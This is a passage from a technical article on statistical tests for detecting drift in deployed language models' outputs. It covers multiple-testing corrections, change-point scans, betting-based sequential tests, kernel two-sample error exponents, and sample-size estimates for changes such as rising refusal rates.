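A level of 0.05 limits the chance of a false alarm in a single test to 5%. Over m independent tests of an unchanged model, each at level α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. For thirty daily tests at the 5% level, this is 78.5%.

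Daily tests are rarely independent, because they usually compare each day's outputs with the same reference sample. If that sample happens to contain too many refusals, every later sample will seem to contain too few. With equal sample sizes and a normal approximation, the results of any two tests have a correlation of one half. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days to about 51%, but the expected number is still 1.5, so false alarms come in clusters. If the reference sample's refusal rate is two standard errors from the true rate, each daily test has a 22% chance of a false alarm as long as that sample is used.

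A second alarm is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the tests were independent. A larger reference sample reduces the correlation between tests. If it is ten times the size of each live sample, the correlation is 1/11.

The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. For thirty tests at an overall level of 0.05, each test has a level of about 0.0017. The correction works however the tests depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. However, each test must be able to produce p-values small enough to meet the lower level. To reach 0.0017, a permutation test needs at least 599 random shuffles and, if the two samples are equal in size, at least seven outputs in each. For a year of daily tests, the level per test is 0.00014 and the minimum is 7,299 shuffles.

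If monitoring has no end date, one can divide α unequally among the daily tests, for instance by running the test on day s at level α/[s(s + 1)]. These levels add up to α over an unlimited future. But with α = 0.05, the level falls to about 4 in 10 million by day 365, so detecting a late change requires very strong evidence. Song lists detecting late changes under such a guarantee as an open problem.

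A monitor may not need so strict a guarantee. Song distinguishes limits on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, limits on that chance up to a set date, and limits on the average time until the first one. Independent daily tests at a level of 1/365 produce a false alarm after one year on average, but the chance of one within the first year is 63%, and one is certain eventually. An engineering team that has time to read some outputs once a year might accept this, but a regulator whose alarm triggers an investigation of a company probably should not.

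### Searching for the date of a change

A change-point scan keeps all the outputs in order and looks for the date that best divides them into "before" and "after", instead of comparing each day with a fixed reference sample. It computes the MMD at every candidate date and raises an alarm if the largest value exceeds a threshold.

A scan that looks for a change at many candidate dates needs a higher threshold than a test at one date chosen in advance. Song ran five kinds of scan on simulated sequences of 120 observations, each with 73 candidate dates. Thresholds calibrated for one date chosen in advance gave false alarm rates between 4.2% and 5.7% at that date. When Song applied the same thresholds to the largest value over all dates, the rates rose to between 30.1% and 51.2%. Recalibrating on the largest value lowered them to between 4.1% and 6.1%.

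Zhu and colleagues extend the distribution-free threshold to this problem. For N outputs in order and candidate dates from a to b, their threshold is

γ = 2√(K/a) + 2√(K/(N − b)) + √(2KN ln(2N/α) / c),

where c is the smaller of a(N − a) and b(N − b). The derivation gives each candidate date a share α/N of the permitted false alarms. With 1,000 outputs, a search from the 200th to the 800th, K = 1 and α = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.65, compared with 0.35 for a single split in the middle. The number of dates enters only through a logarithm. Much of the increase comes instead from the short stretches of data at either end of the search, which is why scans leave out the earliest and latest dates.

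In large samples, the chance of missing a change falls at the same exponential rate as if the date of the change were known. The theorem behind this result assumes that the change lies within the search range and leaves a fixed share of the data on each side.

In practice a permutation threshold is again much lower. The program repeatedly shuffles the order of the outputs, reruns the whole search and records the largest value. If it also tries several bandwidths, it has to try them all in each shuffle.

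A scan also estimates when the change happened, which helps match an alarm to a provider's announcement. However, a scan can detect changes reliably and still date them poorly. In one of Song's simulations, the distribution changed after the 60th observation but kept the same mean and covariance. A scan based on nearest neighbours detected 499 of 500 changes but typically placed them around the 34th observation. A scan based on energy distance, which is equivalent to the MMD with a suitable kernel, detected 487 and was typically off by two observations.

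### Betting against "no change"

A scan still analyses a finished set of data, and repeating it every day would raise the false alarm rate again. Sequential tests by betting keep the rate at its level even if someone checks the evidence after every output and stops at any time. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021) developed a kernel version in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*.

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the model has changed. In round t she chooses a payoff function f_t and stakes a fraction λ_t of her money, using only what she has seen so far. As *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) sets out the rules, the payoff can never be below −1, and it must average zero if there has been no change. After she sees the new data Z_t, her wealth becomes

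W_t = W_{t−1} (1 + λ_t f_t(Z_t)).

The test raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at a level of 0.05.

If the model has not changed, the game is fair, and she cannot expect to make money however she bets or chooses when to quit. If she had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, she could quit at that point and finish with more, on average, than the one unit she started with, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole of the monitoring, however often anyone looks, a result known as Ville's inequality.

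To bet on refusals, she can draw one old and one new output in each round. The payoff is +1 if only the new output is a refusal, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. If the refusal rate is still 10%, a win and a loss each have probability 0.09. If it has risen to 20%, she wins with probability 0.18 and loses with probability 0.08. With a constant stake of 0.2, the logarithm of her wealth grows by about 0.015 a round, so she needs about 200 pairs to reach 20. With the best constant stake, about 0.38, she would need about 150.

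In a real test, the bettor does not know what kind of change to bet on. Shekhar and Ramdas have her estimate the witness function from earlier outputs, then bet on the difference between its values at the next pair of outputs, one old and one new. Her wealth grows faster when the change is larger, so nobody has to choose the sample size in advance, and the test needs no permutations.

If she knew both distributions, her best strategy would be to multiply her wealth by Q(b)/P(b) for each new output b. The logarithm of her wealth would then grow by D(Q‖P) per output on average. In the refusal example that is 0.044 nats, so her wealth would reach 20 after about 67 new outputs.

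Betting also relaxes the need for exchangeability over time. Shekhar and Ramdas extend their method to distributions that vary from round to round, as long as the old and new outputs have the same distribution within each round when the model has not changed. A monitor that sends both models the same question in each round could therefore use different questions from week to week.

However, each round uses up an old output, because a bet on an output the gambler has already seen would not be fair. Someone who stored 2,000 outputs from a closed endpoint can play 2,000 rounds, and then needs access to the old model again.

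A long period without change also delays detection. With a constant stake of 0.2 and no change, the gambler typically has about 0.025 units left after 1,000 pairs. If refusals rise only then, she needs about 450 further pairs instead of 200. Lowering the stake when bets stop making a profit reduces the loss. She can also start new bets regularly and combine them, but without further adjustment the combination no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Song describes detectors of this kind that guarantee an average of at least 1/α rounds before the first false alarm. For an average of at least a year at 100 pairs a day, the threshold would have to be 36,500 instead of 20.

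### A betting test on language models

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) applies a betting test to drift. The test sends each prompt to a baseline model and to the current model, and an automatic grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity. The test compares the distributions of these scores rather than the texts. A small neural network φ replaces the kernel's witness function. After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the scores so far and then bets on the next batch.

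Their main addition is a tolerance ε for changes too small to matter. They define the distance between two score distributions as the largest difference in average that any network of the permitted kind can produce. The hypothesis of "no change" becomes "a distance of at most ε". For an old score s and a new score s′, the wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(s) − φ(s′)) / e^ε.

If the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the gambler still cannot expect to gain. At ε = 0.0072, dividing by e^ε on each of 1,000 prompts reduces the gambler's money by a factor of about 1,300, which only a larger change can overcome.

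The researchers fine-tuned three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, on unsafe answers, saving ten versions of each during training. The original and altered models then continued prompts from a public collection designed to elicit toxic text. With the tolerance ε set to 0 and α = 0.05, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. The test needed fewer prompts for versions that differed more from the original, and the researchers summarise the requirement as hundreds of prompts.

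In comparisons of each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a classical comparison of two samples of numbers, was also run after every 25 prompts, without correction for the repeated testing. Its false alarm rate was 8.3% for two of the models and zero for the third. Each rate comes from only 24 runs, so 8.3% means two false alarms, which is weak evidence of inflation. Both samples in each comparison also came from the same prompts, which makes their scores more alike than the test assumes and probably reduced its false alarms.

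The next experiment fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to safety. All five versions became more toxic. The most toxic one had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

The researchers set a strict tolerance by measuring how far the toxicity scores moved when they changed Llama 3's sampling settings, including raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2. The distance was 0.0038. With a tolerance that low, the test detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. It detected each version less often as the tolerance approached that version's true distance. A test on the full texts might well have flagged the change of temperature. Scoring only toxicity keeps such changes from raising alarms, but it hides any drift that doesn't change toxicity.

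For translation, the tolerance was 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3's translations with and without worked examples in the prompt. The score was BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Worked examples raised Llama 3's average from 0.168 to 0.177, while Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages, averaged 0.297. The test distinguished Aya from Llama 3 in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

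The result was different with larger models. Worked examples raised the average score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.079 to 0.121, which raised the tolerance to 0.0604. The larger Aya model averaged 0.123, over 50% higher than Llama 3 without examples, yet the test raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The test worked as intended, because switching models changed the scores about as much as a better prompt would have.

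The tolerance is also hard to measure. Richter and colleagues found that estimates of the distance between Llama 3 and its more altered versions kept rising as they added training data, up to the full prompt collection. A tolerance set from a small sample may therefore be lower than the true distance it should allow, and a change the user meant to accept can then raise an alarm.

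## How fast does the chance of missing a change fall, and why does the kernel not affect the rate?

A test can keep its false alarm rate at α and still miss real changes. For a fixed change, the missed-detection probability β of a good test falls exponentially with the number of observations N. The error exponent is the value that −(1/N) ln β approaches as N grows. If the exponent is 0.01 nats per observation and N is large, each additional 230 or so observations divide β by about ten.

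The exponent leaves out every factor that changes more slowly than exponentially with sample size. At ordinary sample sizes, these factors can matter more than the exponent.

### Two known distributions

In the easiest case, an auditor knows both P, the old model's output distribution, and Q, the output distribution of the only model that could have replaced it. She collects m live outputs and sums ln[P(y)/Q(y)] over them. The best test raises an alarm when the sum falls below a threshold.

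If the model has not changed, the average of these logarithms settles near D(P‖Q), which is defined as their expected value under P. To keep false alarms below α, she has to accept most samples with an average near that value. Each of those samples is about exp(−mD(P‖Q)) times as probable under Q as under P, so the chance of a miss is about that size. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the best test's −(1/m) ln β approaches D(P‖Q) as m grows, for every α strictly between 0 and 1, provided the divergence is positive and finite.

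We can calculate exactly the chance β of missing the bug that puts Thai characters into 1% of answers. A test that raises an alarm whenever Thai appears never gives a false alarm, because the old model never produced any Thai. It misses the bug only if none of the m answers contains Thai, so β = 0.99ᵐ = exp(−0.01005m). The rate, 0.01005, is D(P‖Q).

If the auditor accepts a 5% false alarm rate, she can also raise an alarm at random on 5% of the samples without Thai. This lowers β to 0.95 × 0.99ᵐ. The false alarm rate changes the factor in front but not the error exponent.

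### Sanov's theorem

Someone who does not know Q cannot compute those logarithms and has to judge by the sample's empirical distribution, which is the share of the sample that each output makes up. By Sanov's theorem, m draws from Q have an empirical distribution close to another distribution R with probability about exp(−mD(R‖Q)). For a set of distributions, the exponent is the smallest D(R‖Q) in the set, because a rare event in a large sample nearly always happens in the most likely way it can.

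If a model refuses 20% of the time, the chance that at most 10% of its outputs are refusals has an exponent of 0.037 nats per output, the divergence of a 10% refusal rate from a 20% one. With 100 outputs the actual chance is 0.0057, or 0.052 nats per output. With 1,000 outputs it is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸, or 0.039 nats per output. Both figures are above 0.037 because of the sub-exponential factor, whose effect per output shrinks slowly as the number of outputs grows.

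The proof for a finite number t of possible outputs is a counting argument. A sample of size m can have at most (m + 1)ᵗ different empirical distributions. Each such distribution R has a probability of at most exp(−mD(R‖Q)) under Q, and at least that divided by (m + 1)ᵗ. As m grows, the exponential outweighs any power of m, so only the smallest divergence affects the rate. If each output is recorded only as a refusal or not, t is 2. For answers of 250 tokens, t is about 10¹²⁷⁷. The theorem still holds, but this argument then gives no useful bound at any sample size anyone could collect.

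Zhu and colleagues first use Sanov's theorem for a monitor that knows P exactly but not Q. Their test raises an alarm when the MMD between P and the live empirical distribution exceeds a threshold that shrinks to zero. Its exponent is D(P‖Q), the same as for the auditor who knows both distributions. Hoeffding showed in 1965 that a test can achieve this exponent without knowledge of Q when there are finitely many possible outputs. Not knowing how the model might change does not reduce the exponent, though it can make the sub-exponential factor much worse.

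### The theorem for two samples

Someone monitoring a closed endpoint knows neither distribution and has only n reference outputs and m live ones. Suppose that both samples grow and the reference share n/(n + m) approaches some number c between 0 and 1. Define

D* = inf over R of [c D(R‖P) + (1 − c) D(R‖Q)],

where R ranges over all distributions and "inf" means the smallest value that the expression reaches or approaches. If D* is finite, the kernel test with the distribution-free threshold has a missed-detection probability of

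β = exp(−(n + m)(D* + o(1))),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero. No other test of the same level has a larger exponent. The kernel must be bounded, continuous and characteristic, but it does not appear in D*. Zhu, Chen and Chen (2018), in *Exponentially Consistent Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, gave an earlier version of the proof.

The test misses a change when the old and new samples look alike, which requires both to resemble some common distribution R. The term c D(R‖P) measures how unlikely this is for the old sample, and (1 − c) D(R‖Q) measures how unlikely it is for the new one. D* is the smallest possible sum of these two terms, reached at the R that both samples are most likely to resemble.

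The proofs by Zhu and colleagues use powers of 2 in some steps, to match their base-2 logarithms, and powers of e in others. The theorem is correct in either base if one uses it consistently. Putting a D* computed in bits into the formula above would overstate the exponent by 44%.

### A formula for D*

The minimum has a closed form. Collect the logarithms in the definition:

c D(R‖P) + (1 − c) D(R‖Q) = Σ R(y) ln [R(y) / (P(y)ᶜ Q(y)¹⁻ᶜ)].

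The products P(y)ᶜ Q(y)¹⁻ᶜ do not add up to 1, so let Z be their sum and define a distribution R*(y) = P(y)ᶜ Q(y)¹⁻ᶜ / Z. The right-hand side becomes D(R‖R*) − ln Z. Only the first part depends on R, and its smallest value is zero, when R = R*. Therefore

D* = −ln Σ P(y)ᶜ Q(y)¹⁻ᶜ,

or −ln ∫ pᶜ q¹⁻ᶜ for distributions with densities p and q.

When the two samples are the same size, c = 1/2 and D* is the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σ √(P(y)Q(y)). *Second-Order Asymptotics of Two-Sample Tests* (Harsha, Ravi and Koch, 2026) gives the exponent as twice this distance because it counts the observations in only one of the two samples.

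When refusals rise from 10% to 20%, the sum is √(0.9 × 0.8) + √(0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.98995, so D* is about 0.0101 nats per observation. Under the compromise distribution R*, one response in seven is a refusal. In large samples, a miss typically occurs when both samples contain about 14% refusals, which is more than expected in the reference sample and less than expected in the live one. A miss can also occur when the reference sample has the expected 10% and the live sample happens to match it, but the exponent for this is 0.0183, so it becomes much rarer as the samples grow.

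### Why the test reaches D*

The biased estimate of the MMD is the MMD between the two empirical distributions, so the test misses a change when these distributions lie within the threshold of each other.

The ordinary Sanov theorem covers one sample, and the condition that two samples are close together can't be split into a separate condition on each. Zhu and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to pairs. The chance that the old sample resembles R while the new one resembles S has the exponent c D(R‖P) + (1 − c) D(S‖Q) per observation. For a set of pairs, the exponent is again the smallest value in the set. They prove this first for finitely many outputs, then for general spaces by dividing the outputs into finitely many cells and making the cells finer.

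Now fix a small distance g. The threshold shrinks to zero, so in large enough samples it is below g, and every miss has empirical distributions within g of each other. The exponent of β is then at least

D*(g) = min [c D(R‖P) + (1 − c) D(S‖Q)] over all pairs with MMD(R, S) ≤ g.

D*(g) is less than D* because R and S no longer have to be equal. In the refusal example with equal samples, suppose g allows the two refusal rates to differ by five percentage points, half the true difference. The most likely pair of rates within that limit is then about 12% in the old sample and 17% in the new one, and D*(g) is about 0.0025, a quarter of D*.

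It remains to show that D*(g) rises to D* as g shrinks. Suppose it stayed below D* by some fixed margin. Then there would be pairs (R, S) with smaller and smaller MMD whose exponents were all below D* by at least that margin. Distributions within a given divergence of P form a compact set, as do those within a given divergence of Q, so some sequence of these pairs would converge. The MMD between the two limiting distributions would be zero, and since the kernel is characteristic, they would be the same distribution. The divergence cannot jump upwards in the limit, so this distribution would have an exponent below D*. That contradicts the definition of D* as the minimum exponent over all single distributions.

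The argument also explains why the full rate can take so long to appear. With the distribution-free threshold and the exact-match kernel, an observed difference in refusal rates half the size of the true one is too small to trigger the test until each sample reaches about 12,300 outputs.

### Where the kernel drops out

Distributions converge weakly to P when the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under P. With finitely many possible outputs, this means that the probability of each output converges to its probability under P. A kernel metrizes weak convergence if the MMD to P goes to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly to P.

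Two kernels with this property can give very different values for the same pair of distributions, but the same sequences converge under both. As g shrinks, the pairs allowed under either kernel approach the pairs with R = S, over which the minimum is D*. The kernel affects only how small g has to be before D*(g) gets close to D*.

The choice of kernel can still greatly change the sample size a test needs. For example, a test might record each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0, and use a Gaussian kernel. When refusals rise from 10% to 20%, the squared MMD is 0.0126 with a bandwidth of 1 and 0.0002 with a bandwidth of 10. The exponent is 0.0101 for both kernels, but the distribution-free threshold falls to the true MMD at about 4,900 outputs per sample with the first and about 309,000 with the second. A permutation threshold removes this difference, because with only two outcomes, changing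 the bandwidth multiplies the real estimate and all the shuffled ones by the same number. With richer outputs, the bandwidth also changes which differences count, and permutation doesn't correct for that.

The exact-match kernel is a more extreme case. It is bounded and characteristic, and it is continuous because every function on a discrete set of texts is continuous, so the theorem covers it. A test with this kernel has the optimal exponent even for long answers, although in practice it may never raise an alarm on them.

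The exponent does depend on the kernel's input. If an encoder first turns the answers into vectors, P and Q are distributions of vectors, and D* is usually smaller than it would be for the full texts. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) explains that merging different outputs never increases a Rényi divergence, the family of measures that includes D*. In the running example, a monitor that records only refusals has an exponent of 0.0101, even if the update also rewrote every answer.

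Zhu and colleagues simulated the decay with two-dimensional normal distributions whose means differed by 0.75 in each coordinate, running 1,000 trials for each setting. On a logarithmic scale, β fell in roughly a straight line with both a fixed bandwidth and the median heuristic. The theorem does not cover the median heuristic, which chooses the kernel from the data. β began to fall at much larger sample sizes with the distribution-free threshold than with a resampling threshold. The simulation shows only the start of the decay, because 1,000 trials cannot measure a β much below 0.001.

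Another of their experiments compared two distributions that each consisted of nine clusters in a plane and differed only in the shape of the clusters. With 720 points from each distribution, they either set aside a quarter or half of the data to choose a good bandwidth, or tested on all of it with a bandwidth fixed in advance. Many of the fixed bandwidths did as well as the chosen one or better, because they left more data for the test. This agrees with the theorem, but the data had only two dimensions, while a text embedding has several hundred.

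### A correction to the proof

The proof by Zhu and colleagues relies on a published result that a bounded kernel metrizes weak convergence whenever it is continuous and characteristic. *Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies* (Simon-Gabriel, Barp and colleagues, 2020) showed that this result is wrong for non-compact spaces, including the space of all vectors of a given dimension. There, probability can move off towards infinity while the MMD still goes to zero. The result holds on compact spaces, such as the set of unit-length vectors that many encoders produce. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels metrize weak convergence even on the space of all vectors, because they satisfy a stronger condition.

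The theorem about exponents still holds after the correction, because the compactness argument above doesn't use the claim that a small MMD implies weak convergence. It uses the converse, that weak convergence makes the MMD go to zero, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues confirm for every bounded continuous kernel. It also requires the kernel to be characteristic. The compactness comes from the divergence, which prevents probability from escaping to infinity.

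### Other distances have the same exponent

For finitely many possible outputs, Harsha and colleagues prove more broadly that a test comparing the two empirical distributions achieves the optimal exponent with any smooth divergence that meets a few mild conditions. The squared MMD and the Kullback–Leibler divergence both meet them. The exponent's independence from the kernel is therefore not a special strength of kernel tests, since tests based on other such divergences do equally well in the limit.

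They also calculate the next term for a class that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With n outputs a side and k possible outcomes, −(1/n) ln β is approximately

2D* − √(V/n) √q.

V measures how much the logarithms of R*(y)/P(y) and R*(y)/Q(y) vary when outputs come from R*. The value q is the one that a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. At a level of 0.05, √q is 1.96 for two outcomes and about 11.1 for a hundred. A lower level or more outcomes makes q larger, which slows the approach to the exponent but doesn't change the exponent.

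This formula does not apply to the squared MMD, which, unlike the divergences in that class, gives no extra weight to differences in rare outcomes.

### Why no test can do better

The second half of the theorem does not involve kernels. If both samples came from the compromise distribution R*, there would be no drift, so a test of level α would have to give a negative result with probability at least 1 − α.

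Most pairs of samples from R* are typical, in the sense that their log-likelihood ratios are close to the expected values. A typical pair is less probable under the real distributions P and Q than under R* by a factor of about

exp(−n D(R*‖P) − m D(R*‖Q)) = exp(−(n + m)D*).

The test must accept a set of these pairs whose total probability under R* is nearly 1 − α. The real distributions also produce those pairs occasionally, and the test accepts them then too, because its decision depends only on the outputs. Therefore β is at least about (1 − α) exp(−(n + m)D*). When we take logarithms and divide by n + m, the contribution of the factor 1 − α vanishes as the samples grow.

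The argument requires the test to keep its level at R*, which is neither the old model's distribution nor the new one's. In the example, a model with distribution R* refuses one time in seven. A monitor that is given the old model's exact refusal rate of 10% does not have to control false alarms at R*, so D* does not limit its exponent. That exponent can reach D(P‖Q), or 0.0367 per live output, compared with 0.0202 for a test that uses equal samples and is given neither rate.

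One might also want the false alarm rate to fall exponentially. If P and Q are known, the best exponential rate that both errors can reach together is the Chernoff information. Nielsen (2022), in *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, describes this as the largest value of −ln Σ P(y)ᶜ Q(y)¹⁻ᶜ over all c. Zhu and colleagues point out that a test designed without knowledge of Q cannot reach this rate for every Q, because its false alarm probability depends only on P.

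The Chernoff information is also the largest value D* can take as the split between reference and live outputs varies. In the refusal example, equal sample sizes give a D* within 1% of this maximum. An unequal split offers little benefit for a single comparison if every output costs the same.

### The effect of a larger reference sample

A stored reference sample can serve for many tests, so the exponent per live output is often the more useful number. Dividing D* by the live share 1 − c gives

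D*/(1 − c) = [1/(c − 1)] ln Σ P(y)ᶜ Q(y)¹⁻ᶜ,

which is the Rényi divergence of order c. For finitely many outputs, *Second-Order Asymptotically Optimal Statistical Classification* (2018) finds the same exponent for an older test by Gutman, which compares the empirical distributions by a different divergence. *Universal Neyman-Pearson Classification with a Known Hypothesis* (2022) supplies the proof that Gutman's test cannot exceed it.

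As the reference sample grows relative to the live one, c approaches 1 and the exponent per live output approaches D(P‖Q). D* goes to zero, but only because it divides the exponent by a count that includes the growing number of reference outputs.

Suppose the outputs are normally distributed numbers and an update moves their mean by δ standard deviations. Then D* = c(1 − c)δ²/2, and the exponent per live output is cδ²/2. This exponent is δ²/4 when the two samples are the same size and doubles to δ²/2 when the reference sample is unlimited. Many other small changes approximately follow the same pattern.

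The table gives the exponent per live output as a share of D(P‖Q) for three changes.

| Reference outputs per live output | Normal distribution, shifted mean | Refusals rise from 10% to 20% | Thai characters appear in 1% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 11% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 79% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A larger reference sample does not help detect the Thai bug. The old model never produces Thai, so the two samples can look alike only if the live sample contains none, and the chance of that depends on the live sample alone. For the other two changes, ten reference outputs per live output give over 90% of the largest possible error exponent.

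The proof for an unlimited ratio needs only the ordinary Sanov theorem. If n grows faster than m, the reference sample's empirical distribution approaches P, and the chance that it does not is at most exp(−mD(P‖Q)). A miss then requires the live sample to resemble P, just as when the reference distribution is known.

### What the theorem assumes

The outputs must be independent draws, so turns of one conversation do not qualify. Zhu and colleagues note that optimality is hard to establish for dependent data even when both distributions are known.

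D* must also be finite. It is infinite when the old and new models have no output in common, for instance if every new answer starts with "Sure!" and no old one did. β then falls faster than any exponential rate, so the changes this condition excludes are easy to detect.

The theorem also holds P and Q fixed while the samples grow without limit. Someone planning a monitor usually has a limited budget and wants to find the smallest change the monitor can detect. If the difference between two refusal rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the samples grow, β approaches a constant instead of falling exponentially.

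The proof requires a threshold that shrinks to zero whatever the data are. A permutation threshold depends on the outputs and on random shuffles. Because β is exponentially small, even very rare cases of an unusually high threshold could account for most of it. Zhu and colleagues suggest computing both the permutation threshold and the distribution-free one, and using the lower. Whenever this test misses a change, the distribution-free test would miss it too, so the exponent is at least D*.

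Using the lower threshold means raising an alarm whenever either test would, so the combined test guarantees the level α only in large samples. Running the permutation test at level 0.049 and the distribution-free test at level 0.001 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 0.05 at every sample size. The exponent is unchanged because it does not depend on the level.

In the experiments in *Universal Hypothesis Testing with Kernels* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the resampling threshold was always lower than the distribution-free one, so taking the minimum would have changed nothing. A short calculation explains why for a permutation test that tries every relabelling. With n outputs a side and scores between 0 and K, the biased estimate of the squared MMD averages at most 4K/(2n − 1) over all relabellings, whatever the outputs are. At most 5% of the relabellings can exceed 20 times that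 average, so the 5% threshold for the MMD is at most about 6.3√(K/n), compared with 7.84√(K/n) for the distribution-free one. Since this bound shrinks to zero as n grows for any data, the full permutation test reaches D* without the remedy. The calculation does not cover unlucky draws when the program tries only 1,000 random shuffles.

### Faster estimates of the MMD

The theorem does not cover the linear-time estimate, which uses each output in only one small group of comparisons. It also does not cover block tests, which divide the outputs into blocks, estimate the squared MMD within each block and average the results. These averages are not distances between the two full empirical distributions. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so the average can be near zero even when the full samples look quite different. Sanov's theorem then gives no useful bound.

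Zhu and colleagues say only that their method fails to establish optimality for such tests. In the refusal example, one can show that the linear-time test falls short. Each group contains two old and two new outputs. Under the exact-match kernel, its score is 2 with probability 0.0388, −2 with probability 0.0288 and 0 otherwise. A miss happens when the average of these scores is close to zero or below. The exponent of that event is

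−ln[1 − (√0.0388 − √0.0288)²] ≈ 0.00074 per group,

or about 0.00019 per observation. That is about 54 times smaller than D*, and it depends on the kernel, because the kernel determines the scores.

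## What sample size does the exponent predict, and how does it compare with what is needed?

By the theorem, β = exp(−(n + m)(D* + o(1))). If the two samples are equal in size and we drop the o(1) term, this becomes β = exp(−2nD*), so a monitor that may miss a change with probability β needs

n = ln(1/β) / (2D*)

outputs per side. For β = 0.01 the numerator is about 4.6. When refusals rise from 10% to 20%, D* is 0.0101 and the rule gives 228.

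The o(1) term tends to zero as n grows, but the theorem does not bound it at any particular n. We can therefore judge the rule only by testing it on changes for which we can calculate the required sample size. The two calculations below are new and unpublished. The first covers a small change in every output, and the second covers a large change in a few outputs.

### A small shift in every output

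Suppose a monitor scores each output, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an update raises their mean by δ = 0.5. Then D* = δ²/8 = 1/32, and for β = 0.01 the rule gives 74 outputs per side.

The best test for this change compares the two sample averages and raises an alarm if the live one is higher by a large enough margin. It needs

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² / δ²

outputs per side, where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. No other test that keeps its level for every mean can do better. The table compares its requirements with the rule.

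| Missed-detection probability β | Rule | Best test, α = 0.5 | Best test, α = 0.05 | Best test, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 | 14 | 69 | 153 |
| 0.01 | 74 | 44 | 127 | 235 |
| One in a million | 222 | 181 | 328 | 493 |
| One in a trillion | 443 | 396 | 603 | 821 |

The rule omits α, although the required sample size at β = 0.01 varies by a factor of five with the level. With 74 outputs per side, the best test misses the shift 8% of the time at a level of 0.05 and 52% of the time at a level of 0.001. The rule is also not a strict lower bound, since a test with a false alarm rate of 50% needs only 44 outputs per side. Within each column, the ratio of the required sample size to the rule's prediction approaches 1 as β falls, as the theorem implies, but slowly. At a level of 0.05, the ratio is 1.7 for β = 0.01 and still 1.4 for β = 10⁻¹².

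The best test also assumes that the mean will rise. At a level of 0.05, it needs 127 outputs per side, while a version that detects a shift in either direction needs 147.

A kernel test uses even less information about the change. With the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/4), the squared MMD is √2(1 − e^(−1/32)) ≈ 0.0435, so the MMD is about 0.209. A normal approximation suggests that a kernel test with the correct 5% threshold needs roughly 170 outputs per side, not many more than the best two-directional test. The distribution-free threshold of 7.84/√n falls below the true MMD only beyond about 1,410 outputs per side. At that size the test still misses the shift nearly half the time, whereas the rule predicts a β of about 4 × 10⁻³⁹. Reducing β to 0.01 with this threshold takes roughly 2,000 outputs per side.

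In one dimension, the sample size the rule predicts is too small by a factor of about two for a well-calibrated kernel test and about 27 for the test in the theorem. The same shift in 768 dimensions has the same D*, but is much harder to detect with a kernel test.

### A new behaviour in 1% of outputs

Suppose an update replaces 1% of answers with something the old model never produced, like the Thai characters in Anthropic's bug, and leaves the rest unchanged. If a share ε of answers is affected, D* = −½ ln(1 − ε), which is about 0.005 when ε is 0.01. The rule then gives about 458 outputs per side. With that many outputs, the live sample has a 1% chance of containing no affected answer, since 0.99⁴⁵⁸ ≈ 0.01.

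A monitor that knows in advance which behaviour to look for can count it. One occurrence in the live sample and none in the reference sample is weak evidence of drift, because a single occurrence of a behaviour that both models produce very rarely would be in the live sample half the time. If there are k occurrences, all in the live sample, a permutation test that looks only for increases has a p-value of about 2⁻ᵏ, so a level of 0.05 requires five occurrences. For a 99% chance of at least five, the live sample must contain 11.6 on average, which takes about 1,160 outputs. At a level of 0.5, a single occurrence would be enough, and the rule would be exactly right.

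The permutation test is somewhat conservative here. A fixed rule that raises an alarm when the behaviour appears at least three times in the live sample and never in the reference sample needs about 840 outputs per side, still nearly twice what the exponent predicts. Its false alarm rate is at most about 4.5%, whatever the behaviour's true frequency.

The distribution-free MMD test does much worse. If R is the distribution of the new answers, the live distribution is (1 − ε)P + εR, so its mean embedding differs from the old one by ε(μ_R − μ_P), and

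MMD(P, Q) = ε MMD(P, R).

If the MMD between the old answers and the new behaviour is 1, the MMD between the old and live distributions is 0.01. The threshold of 7.84/√n falls to 0.01 at about n = 615,000 outputs per side, when the live sample contains over 6,000 examples of the new behaviour.

| Share of affected answers | Rule | Count of the behaviour, permutation threshold | MMD, distribution-free threshold |
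|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 113 | 6,150 |
| 1% | 458 | 1,160 | 615,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 11,600 | 61,500,000 |

When the behaviour becomes ten times rarer, the rule and the count need ten times as many outputs, while the MMD test needs a hundred times as many. The count requires a fixed number of affected outputs, and their expected number is nε, so n grows as 1/ε. The MMD is proportional to ε and its threshold to 1/√n, so n grows as 1/ε².

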